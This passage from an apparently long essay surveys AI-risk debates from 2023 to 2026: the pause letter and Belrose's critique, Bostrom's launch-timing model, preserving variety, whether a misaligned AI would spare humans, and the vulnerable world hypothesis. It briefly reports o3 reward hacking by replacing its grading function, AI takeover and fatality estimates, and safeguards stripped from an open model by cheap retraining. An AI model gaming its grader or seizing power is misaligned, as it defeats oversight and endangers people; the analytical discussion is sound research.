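| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each side's best choice is now to do whatever its rival does. Both would be content to hold back if each trusted the other to do the same, so talking is useful in a way that it isn't in the ordinary arms race.

With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of destruction is below 45%, while joining a rival who is already building is worthwhile up to 90%. Her payoffs are invented, and human extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a project. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only below about 1%. Joining a rival is still worthwhile up to 90%, because in this game a second builder doesn't increase the danger. The game therefore gives a strong reason not to start a race and a much weaker reason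 to drop out of one.

Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, misaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival put everything into speed. The other side's best response was still to put all its effort into safety, because half of the benefit carried over to the rival, who was likely to win anyway. She didn't think much of these models, but they were enough to show that racing is not obviously the right response to a reckless competitor.

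### The pause letter

Three months later the idea became a public campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, the week before. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. Governments would impose one if the developers couldn't arrange it quickly. Other AI research could continue.

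During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted developers to help governments set up regulators, track large collections of computing power, make companies liable for harm, and pay for safety research.

Most of the letter's reasons concern pace. It describes a race in which planning has not kept up with development, and it calls for giving society time to adapt. Its warnings about propaganda and lost jobs could come true even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. The letter addresses objectives less directly. It warns that not even the creators of these systems can understand, predict or reliably control them, and it uses the word "aligned" once, in a list of eight qualities that researchers should improve. It therefore proposes slowing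 development, partly to give people time to work on objectives.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories when the letter came out, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By May 5 there were 27,565. Bengio and Omohundro signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu and three researchers at DeepMind. So did Russell, who in 2014 had called regulation of basic research infeasible, though the letter targeted a few enormous training runs, not basic research. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admitted that pranksters had added some false names early on, and that not all the real signatories agreed with everything in the letter.

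No pause followed the letter. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. But the letter made slowing AI a normal thing to argue about, and the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on it in September 2023, about when the six months would have ended.

### How a pause could backfire

In the sharpest criticism that week, *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time. She said researchers need to watch it misbehave, correct it and try again, and a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to practise on. As evidence, she pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI systems to study. In her view, the theoretical work of those years achieved very little and left behind some misleading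 ideas.

The reward hacking that METR later found in o3 supports part of this argument, since researchers learned something from a stronger model that they could not have learned as well from GPT-4. But Belrose also thought GPT-4 was already about as aligned as anyone could imagine, and the same finding shows that this guaranteed little about its successors. Researchers also had plenty left to learn about GPT-4 itself, so a pause then would have lost less feedback than one that began when they had nearly finished studying the models they had.

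Belrose's more general reason for optimism was that developers can inspect and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how to change each connection to improve the system's performance on any measure developers choose. She thought it would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan wouldn't improve the score. This is a good argument that developers have powerful tools, but those tools don't help if the chosen measure leaves something out. As Christiano had pointed out, a system that behaves well in order to gain influence could also score just as well as an honest one.

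She also worried about what would happen when a pause ended, because chips would keep improving during it. The computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could suddenly train far stronger systems. This stored-up capacity is called a hardware overhang. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misalignment came from sudden jumps of this kind, so a pause could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

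The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. At the same rate, chips improve by only about 15% in six months, so the objection is much stronger against a ten-year ban than against the pause in the letter. An overhang deprives people of the chance to gain experience with the systems in between, but it does not bring powerful AI sooner than if nobody had paused. Governments could reduce the loss by raising the limit in steps. Belrose accepted that a gradual end would be better but doubted that governments would manage it, particularly if countries outside the agreement were catching up.

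She expected some countries to stay outside any agreement because they could gain enormous wealth and military power by doing so. Research would then move to places with weaker safety rules, or go underground. An agreement that included everyone worried her even more, because enforcing it might require a world authority strong enough to become a permanent tyranny. Yudkowsky had already written that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

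How much this matters depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is. In the discussion that followed, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40% if a global ban worked, and the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 1 or 2%. On those figures, a ban is clearly a mistake. Someone who thinks misaligned AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone could accept her estimate of tyranny and still prefer the ban. Her estimate also seems too high to apply to every kind of enforcement, since inspecting a few hundred large data centres takes much less power than watching everyone who owns a computer. But that difference shrinks as training gets cheaper and inspectors have more places to watch.

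A pause might also never end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and they never reopened. The concern is reasonable because the letter's standard was safety beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody knew how to prove that for a powerful AI system, and six months was unlikely to change that. Grace found the idea that AI research would stop forever hard to take seriously. The concern is also in tension with the objection that rivals will ignore a pause, since a widely ignored ban is unlikely to last for centuries. But a critic can consistently raise both objections, as Belrose did, by applying them to different kinds of pause.

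### Choosing what to speed up

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different approach in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who had argued that slowing AI would cost lives that AI could have saved. The manifesto was part of effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible.

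Buterin agreed that technology is usually good for people but thought AI might be an exception. The Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter that he preferred building defensive technologies to giving governments control of AI, an approach he called d/acc. According to the d/acc research group, the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, differential or democratic. The idea resembles Bostrom's differential technological development but puts more emphasis on keeping power spread out.

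For example, better air filters in public buildings would protect people from a new virus without helping anyone to make one. Other technologies, such as programs that find flaws in software, are harder to classify because they help both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them. Defences of this kind could do a lot against criminals with AI tools, or against an AI system no stronger than its rivals, but they would do less against a superintelligence with the wrong objective, which could look for weaknesses that nobody had thought to protect.

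Buterin also seems to have seen the need for a way to slow AI down. According to Bitcoinist, in January 2025 he described a "soft pause" to be used if making companies liable for harm proved too weak. The most powerful AI chips would need fresh signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, reported that Buterin still preferred this to a ban on new data centres. A soft pause would avoid some of the drawbacks of stopping too early, but it would help only if people recognised the emergency in time.

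### How long is it worth waiting?

Accelerationists mainly argue that delay has victims too. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 31 million in six months. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, people it could have saved would die during every month of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what this implies for people alive now. He compared humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

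In his simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of disaster, which means any x below about 97%. The limit is this high mostly because of the extra centuries. If success added only 20 years of life, it would be 33%.

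People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. The table gives the waiting times that maximise life expectancy, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for several levels of current risk and several rates at which safety work reduces that risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
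| **10%** | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly. Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and the wait can be short if it achieves a lot.

Bostrom's formulas imply that people should launch once the remaining risk of killing everyone falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the risk was at the start. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%. At that point, another year of waiting would lower the chance of disaster by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of the people who might have benefited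 would die first.

A more detailed version separates the years before anyone can build such a system from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go unusually well just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. When people can also choose how quickly to reach that stage, it's often best to hurry there and then pause, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

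This leads from Belrose's point about feedback to a different conclusion. If researchers learn most from the most advanced systems, a pause is worth more late than early, provided that they can test the system safely and someone is able to stop development. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leaders are only months apart, which might not leave enough time for a pause of 1.3 years. Developing AI quickly before the pause could shrink the lead further.

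The results also depend on counting only people already alive. Bostrom says so plainly, and he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations. Someone who gives those generations great weight would keep waiting as long as safety work reduced the danger from AI faster than other dangers built up. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as a case for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A comment in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends concern for existing people as one part of a wider ethics. That is a fair reason to do the calculation, but it means nobody should set a launch date by this part alone. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

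### Taking the first future

Bostrom's simple model has two outcomes, a good future and extinction. In a later short essay, Grace considered what would follow if extinction were impossible. She still thought care might matter more than speed, because advanced AI could lead to many different futures, and the first systems will shape later ones. For instance, she would expect events to go quite differently if the first AI with human abilities were a simulation of a human brain than if it were a language model. People who want to go as fast as possible are in effect asking for the first future that anyone finds a way to reach, and there is no particular reason to think it will be the best.

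Suppose there are ten possible futures, each with a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The first to come along is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the ten is worth about 0.91 on average. Waiting helps here only if people can tell which futures are better and can choose among them. If they wait and then pick at random, they only delay getting the same average of 0.5.

Critics of the essay asked how extra time would lead to better choices, and Grace didn't describe a mechanism in detail. Competition between companies could lead to the same future whether it took five years or fifty. A slowdown that needed heavy-handed enforcement might even remove some of the better options. The argument is also weaker for choices people can revise later, and strongest for those that are hard to reverse, such as which values the first very powerful systems have and who controls them. There,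 speed could deprive people of much of what they might have had, even if every system did exactly what its makers intended.

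## 2023 to 2026: arguments about preserving diverse life and experience

Grace's argument for taking care assumes that some possible futures are much better than others. One future could be better than another because it has more variety, meaning more species, cultures, kinds of mind and kinds of experience. How bad it would be to lose variety depends on why it matters, and people value it for at least three separate reasons.

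### Three reasons to keep variety

Some people think variety is valuable in itself. They would say a world with whales, octopuses and bats is better than one with only whales, even if the whales are just as happy and nobody ever sees the other animals. Variety is also useful. If farmers grow many strains of wheat, they still have something to eat when a fungus kills one strain. Preserving variety also protects against mistakes about what is valuable. People who aren't sure whether insects feel anything can keep insects alive while they find out.

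One of these reasons can fail while another still holds. If a seed bank could replace any strain of wheat within a season, farmers would lose little by growing only one, but someone who values living variety for its own sake would still object. If people became certain about what is valuable, they would no longer need variety as insurance, though it might still be useful.

Making several kinds of digital mind insures against choosing one that isn't conscious, but it doesn't by itself raise the expected number of conscious minds. Suppose exactly one of three possible kinds is conscious, and people have no idea which. If they make only one kind, there is a one in three chance that every mind is conscious and a two in three chance that none is. If they make equal numbers of each kind, a third of the minds are certain to be conscious. The expected share is one third either way. Spreading the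 resources is better only if people prefer a safe result to a gamble, or if they can later find out which kind is conscious and convert the rest, so most of the benefit of insurance comes from having time to learn.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies the argument from usefulness to minds. An animal that had to eat poison to learn that it was harmful would not survive long, so evolution supplied proxies, such as a dislike of bitter tastes. Each proxy is crude, since some poisonous fruit is sweet. Evolution therefore added many more, for different problems and periods, and nothing in the animal combines them into one score. Fear, hunger and curiosity keep one another from going to extremes, and a weak motive can take over when circumstances change, as fear does when a twig cracks in the dark. Heylighen concludes that plural values make an intelligence more robust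 and are not a flaw that a superintelligence would remove.

He also denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together from human writing. He argues that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He adds that a machine that judged every step only by its effect on paperclips would have too many possibilities to search. Even chess has about 30^60 possible sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe.

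The size of the search offers little protection. Chess programs beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of those sequences, and a machine can find one harmful plan without comparing all the others. Learning from human writing didn't stop o3 from replacing the function that graded its work. Heylighen accepts that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would invite reward hacking, and training on task scores pushes models somewhat in that direction. Having many values also doesn't mean valuing many kinds of thing, since an AI could balance a hundred competing concerns that had nothing to do with whales.

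### A hundred kinds of experience

As an invented example, suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources to divide among 100 kinds of experience, and each kind is worth the square root of its share. Each extra unit given to one kind therefore adds less value than the last, a milder version of the idea behind the boredom example. The total value is 10 if one kind gets everything and 100 if each kind gets one unit.

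Now suppose an optimiser counts every unit of resources as worth 1, or 1.01 if spent on its favourite kind. It will give everything to the favourite, and 90% of the value will be lost. The loss depends heavily on how quickly additional units of the same kind lose value.

| Value of a kind that gets a share s | Everything to one kind | Equal shares for 100 kinds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **√s** | 10 | 100 | 90% |
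| **s^0.9** | 63 | 100 | 37% |
| **s** | 100 | 100 | None |

In the last row, value is linear, so the hundredth unit of an experience is worth as much as the first. Variety then adds nothing, and the optimiser does no harm by ignoring it. This result depends on the table's assumption that all kinds of experience are equally good. If the optimiser's favourite kind were worth only half as much per unit as the others, half the value would be lost, and if it were worth nothing, all the value would be lost. The linear view also implies that if one kind of experience were even slightly better than the rest, the ideal future would contain only that kind.

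The loss in the first row comes mainly from the optimiser's failure to take square roots, rather than from its slight preference for one kind. An optimiser that took square roots but multiplied the favourite's value by 1.01 would divide the resources almost equally and lose less than 0.0001% of the value. Even if it multiplied the favourite's value by 10, it would give that kind about half the resources, and the total would still be 77. As in the 12-unit example, wrong weights do much less harm if the optimiser values things more when they are scarce.

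In "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse were less optimistic about how much error a good future can tolerate. They argued that a future could avoid extinction and seem wonderful to most people today, yet contain only a small part of the possible value. For instance, a civilisation might treat digital minds badly or use the resources of space for the wrong things. If the value of the future is roughly a product of many such factors, one bad mistake or several moderate ones can lose most of it. Ten factors that each reach 80% of their best level, for example, multiply to about 11% of the best possible value.

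Their conclusion is more worrying for people who think value rises in proportion to resources, since nearly all the resources then have to go to the best use. Someone who thinks value soon levels off can be satisfied with many different futures. Under the square-root view, which falls in between, a uniform future loses much of its value, but a future that kept only 25 of the 100 kinds would still have half the value of one that kept them all. Its value would be the same whichever 25 survived, even if humans were not among them.

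### Would a curious AI keep people?

In 2023 Elon Musk suggested that an AI might preserve humanity without anyone teaching it to value people. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his TruthGPT AI is 'unlikely to annihilate' humanity* reported that he told Fox News he would build an AI to understand the universe, and that it would probably spare humans because they are "an interesting part of the universe". By July he had a new company, xAI, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He also hoped that relying on curiosity would avoid having to decide whose morality to program into an AI.

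Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that plenty of scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. Scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and after finding out, they returned to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He argued that a curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also scan everyone and run simulations that need few resources and take up less room than a living society.

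Musk's argument does give an AI a reason to delay destroying life on Earth. An AI that wanted to understand that life would permanently lose any species it hadn't recorded if it burned a rainforest before studying it. But this reason weakens as the AI's records improve, and it isn't a reason to let animals or people live as they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI interested in its own history could keep human brains in amber, or just a file recording where the atoms used to be.

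They also doubt that a superintelligence would be curious in the human sense. Chess programs win without feeling determined to win, and an AI might test hypotheses very well without finding anything fascinating. Alexander thought goal misgeneralisation would prevent developers from reliably making an AI curious even if they wanted to. For example, an AI rewarded for exploring ruins in Guatemala and the moons of Neptune might learn to seek complexity, and eventually prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex by some technical definitions.

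The same problem affects any plan to protect variety by telling an AI to maximise it. In a 2023 parable about this by Nate Soares, a researcher who works with Yudkowsky, an AI fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which no two utterances are alike, and nobody is there to watch them. This universe is extremely varied by a simple count of differences. But people who want variety usually want many kinds of things that matter, so a measure of variety alone is another proxy for what they want.

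Alexander preferred an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. But he also worried that building today's values permanently into AI could end moral progress. People once accepted slavery, for example, then noticed that it contradicted their other principles. His worry applies the insurance argument to opinions, since a society with only one set of values has no others from which to learn that it was wrong.

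Musk later seemed less concerned about the outcome. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for people, but said he would want to be around to see it even if it wasn't.

### The price of leaving people alone

Another hope is that an AI would leave people alone even if it didn't find them interesting, because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI with no concern for people would still kill them. Living things contain energy it could use, and Earth would freeze if it enclosed or dismantled the Sun. People might also build a competing superintelligence. Trade wouldn't protect people once the AI could turn their atoms into better trading partners. Similarly, the number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and many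 of those that remain are alive because some people like horses.

Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had left out how little an AI would lose by sparing humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mainly because keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals they barely care about, including being nice to fictional characters. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could therefore lead an AI to spare them, and Christiano thought a mind formed by a messy training process could easily have one.

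Christiano still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. AIs at war with one another might need every advantage, including resources that people depend on. A weaker AI might kill people to make its threats believable. An AI might also care about humans in a way that harmed them. In the discussion under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), a commenter asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of enjoyment in exercising power over others. Christiano accepted that something like this was possible. He disputed only that the AI would be indifferent enough to use people for their atoms.

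Soares thought making an AI care even slightly about humans would be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He expected that a small concern for "something like humans" would often lead the AI to build an improved imitation and discard the originals. He compared this to people who decide to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals don't suffer. Christiano answered that someone who sincerely wants to help another creature normally notices if the creature hates the help, and tries something else. They disagreed about whether ordinary respect for another's wishes would survive in a mind that optimised much harder than people do.

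Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argued against a cruder version of the hope, that AI would spare Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to send a stranger $77 unless he wants to. The analogy shows that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so took a tiny share of its resources, but Christiano had never claimed that it would. Both sides agreed that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, but disagreed about whether an AI would want to do it at all.

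In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He attributed 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial growth that made Earth uninhabitable, 5 to the struggle for power and 4 to AIs that actively wanted people dead or drastically altered (the figures are rounded). He thought there was roughly a 70% chance that the AIs would care slightly about human survival and that this would be enough to protect people from the industrial growth. Such estimates vary widely because nobody has observed a superintelligence's motives, and a commenter who followed the same reasoning put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15%.

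An AI could keep humans alive without preserving much else. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans while sheltering the human population, or store people as digital copies using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth would take more, though he thinks still less than a billionth.

Very small shares also add little to the variety of the future as a whole. In the square-root example, if the optimiser keeps its favourite kind but divides a billionth of its resources equally among the other 99, the total value rises from 10 to about 10.003. Giving them 1% almost doubles the total, to 19.9, and giving them 17% raises it to 50. Being spared would matter enormously to people alive today, and one participant in the discussion with Soares noted that most people care more about this than about who controls distant galaxies. But the variety of the whole future depends much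 more on whether an AI would share a noticeable fraction.

### Carlsmith on living with different values

Sharing on that scale is partly a question of who has power and what they owe to others. In a 2024 essay series, Carlsmith discussed how people should treat minds with different values, including AIs. In one of the essays, "An even deeper atheism", he asks what happens if people apply the fragility of value to one another. He notes that nothing in the usual argument for fragility limits it to differences between humans and AIs.

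Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future run by them would be nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, might give to the same charities, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would be content to leave it empty. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should trust only their present self, since reading a good book might change their values.

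Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than paperclips, and that people might agree more after reflection. He also suggests that we may be wrong to imagine extreme optimisation. Whatever makes small differences between humans tolerable could do the same for some differences between humans and AIs. This weakens the simplest argument from fragility, but only if the differences are small. It might apply to an AI that learned a slightly odd idea of helpfulness, which could resemble a human with unusual opinions, but not to an AI that wanted only paperclips.

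Carlsmith's alternative draws on how people already live with others they disagree with. His summary, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, calls this "niceness/liberalism/boundaries". He thinks it is wrong to picture humans and AIs as rival paperclip makers who only prefer different products. Human ethics includes rules for sharing power among people with conflicting aims, and following those rules may also prevent conflicts. He warns that the rules alone can't guarantee a good future. In another essay he describes a kind of respect that goes beyond protecting rights or interests. A person who respects an old forest without believing that trees have interests comes close to valuing variety for its own sake.

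Dividing power among many AIs doesn't automatically produce this kind of variety. Carlsmith imagines a universe shared by AIs that each make different office supplies, which would be no more valuable to people than one filled with paperclips. He also points out that fragility applies to AIs' values too, so an AI that expected a future run by humans to be nearly worthless by its own standards would have more reason to seize power, even at some risk. Humans who could credibly promise to share the future would give it less reason to try. Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* describes a similar hope, in which an AI doesn't share human tastes in art or humour but still helps people pursue theirs.

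### Should AI replace people?

Some people think that wanting to keep humans in charge fails to value variety. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He points out that humans succeeded earlier species, and he finds it arrogant to think that our form should last forever. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting. Both remarks appear in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

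The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a more careful argument in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argued that if people can make the future much better with comparatively little sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do so. If they could design artificial creatures with much better lives than humans have, those creatures would make better use of the planet's resources. Shiller concluded that people should arrange for their own extinction to make room for those creatures.

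Christiano sketched another version of the case while explaining what he took Hanson and Sutton to believe. On this view, people today benefit from past changes in values, so they should accept some changes themselves. They shouldn't keep AIs as servants forever just to make sure human values win. The paperclip example is misleading, on this view, because it assumes that whatever AIs create will be sterile and dull.

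Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this moral outlook. They care about minds that run on computer chips and would regard a future frozen in the values of the 21st century as dystopian. They object to the particular successors that a race would produce. Such AIs might not be conscious, and even conscious ones might not want to create other happy minds. Most possible minds also wouldn't care about preserving any way of life except their own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the paradox of tolerance, because people who want a diverse universe can't give all the power to a mind that would make everything the same.

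Shiller's argument depends on people being able to choose what their successors are like, so it supports replacement only after they have solved problems that remain open. His premise that extinction would be a small loss to humans is also doubtful. Variety is a better argument for adding AIs than for replacing people with them. If a new kind of experience joins the 100 in the earlier example and all 101 share the resources equally, the total value rises slightly, to 100.5. If the new kind takes everything and is worth the same as each of the others, the total falls to 10. It would have to be worth ten times as much to bring the total back to 100. Shiller could answer that it might be, and nobody knows how much better than ours an artificial life could be.

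### Animals

Asking an AI to promote human values may leave out most of the creatures that can suffer. In "AI ethics: the case for including animals" (2022), the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse argued that AI ethics had largely ignored animals. AI already affects animals when it helps run factory farms, and driverless cars can hit them. Language models can also learn human prejudices against animals from their training data.

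An AI that managed a farm to produce cheap meat would have reason to reduce the animals' space, because space costs money and the accounts don't include suffering. The animals' suffering is a clear case of an omitted attribute in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The AI could cause it without any fault in its training, since the farmer might want the farm run exactly that way. Whether the objective counts as misspecified depends on whose values people use to judge it. Someone who thinks animals matter could say that the farmer has the wrong objective too.

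Concern for animals and concern for variety often support the same policy, but not always. Saving a rare bird from extinction can require killing thousands of introduced rats, which preserves variety but harms the rats. Raising vast numbers of contented chickens of a single breed would be good for the chickens but add no variety. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one commenter loathed factory farming and would spend heavily to end it, yet had no objection to a future without chickens. An AI that was kind in the same way might treat every living human well but let humanity die out.

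### Losing things before anyone looks

Diverse life and experience are at risk if an AI's objective leaves them out, but also if progress is too hasty. People can't protect something whose value they haven't discovered, or study a species or way of life that has disappeared without a record.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forest contains 100 unknown kinds of insect. Biologists can study five kinds a year, while a project to clear the forest destroys ten kinds a year. After ten years the forest is gone, and the biologists have studied at most half of the insects. If clearing destroys only one kind a year, they can study every surviving kind within 20 years, and at least 80 kinds will still be alive. Slowing the project gives them time to find out whether any of the insects matter.

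But a slow project would still destroy the forest if its managers ignored the survey. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, notes that one set of values could also become permanent during slow growth, though people may have a better chance of preventing it. Yudkowsky once wanted AI as soon as possible, and in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* he and Soares still say it would be a tragedy never to build minds smarter than our own. They want people to use a delay to learn how to build them safely. In the forest example, that means studying the insects and then changing the clearing plan before the forest is gone.

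## 2025: would aligned AI be enough?

The machines that clear the forest in that example could work exactly as their owners want. In 2025, several researchers argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in a similar way, even if every system were aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its users asked. An AI that pursued what humanity as a whole would want after reflection might refuse to clear the forest, but one that only does what its user wants would clear it if the user wanted that. If these researchers are right, correcting the objectives of individual systems isn't enough, and slowing down might not be either.

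### The power that comes with understanding

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argued that people worry too much about whether an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would escape human control. He thinks the power an ASI provides is dangerous whether people or machines use it. Quantum mechanics, worked out in the early twentieth century, made semiconductors and much of modern medicine possible, but it also helped make nuclear weapons possible. Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the danger. A superintelligence would make many more beneficial and dangerous discoveries, and people could use them with far less expertise than they need today.

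Nielsen thinks the obvious answer, training AI to refuse dangerous requests, is unstable. Developers who want an AI to understand the world as deeply as possible have a clear target and can check its answers against reality. But people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share, and an army will draw the line differently from a company selling a chatbot. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology. A superintelligence that refuses dangerous requests therefore doesn't protect people from one without such safeguards.

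### Bostrom's urn

This argument rests on an idea from Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck, not care, and they can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

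The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
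- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their own security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. Nielsen uses a more extreme version, in which the destructive technology is also cheap and easy to make. In Bostrom's version, the technology could be expensive. It might, for example, give rival states a reason to strike first, or let millions of people profit from something that does a little harm to everyone.

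Reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would help less than one might expect. Suppose a technology would devastate civilisation if enough such people had access to it, and the number needed is equally likely to fall within each power of ten between 1 and 100,000. If the world contains 100,000 of them, halving their number lowers the risk by only about 6%, because 50,000 is still enough in nearly every case. Bostrom gives a similar estimate of 5% or 10%. He also rejects a general halt to technology because he thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. In his view, a general solution would need much stronger global governance and policing that can prevent attacks. Belrose feared that such powers could become a permanent tyranny.

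Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones can buy time, but Bostrom writes that it doesn't solve lasting vulnerabilities. How people use that time matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose each year of research at the ordinary pace has a 1% chance of drawing a black ball, and people need 30 years to build institutions that could cope with one. The chance of drawing one too early is then 26%. If AI makes research ten times faster but the institutions still take 30 years to build, 300 years' worth of research happens in that time, and the chance rises to 95%.

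Slowing down would therefore prevent most of the danger in this example, provided that people built the institutions. If they never did, a slowdown would only postpone drawing a black ball. AI could also bring the chance back down to 26% by helping people build the institutions ten times faster, but it is hard to see how it could speed up treaties that rival governments don't want to sign.

### Can institutions adapt?

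Nielsen thinks the best objection to his argument is that people usually deal with problems as they arise. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer and negotiated a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He accepts that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to work for AI in the short term. But it works only if capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and even experts can misjudge a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and added that he spoke as an expert in explosives.

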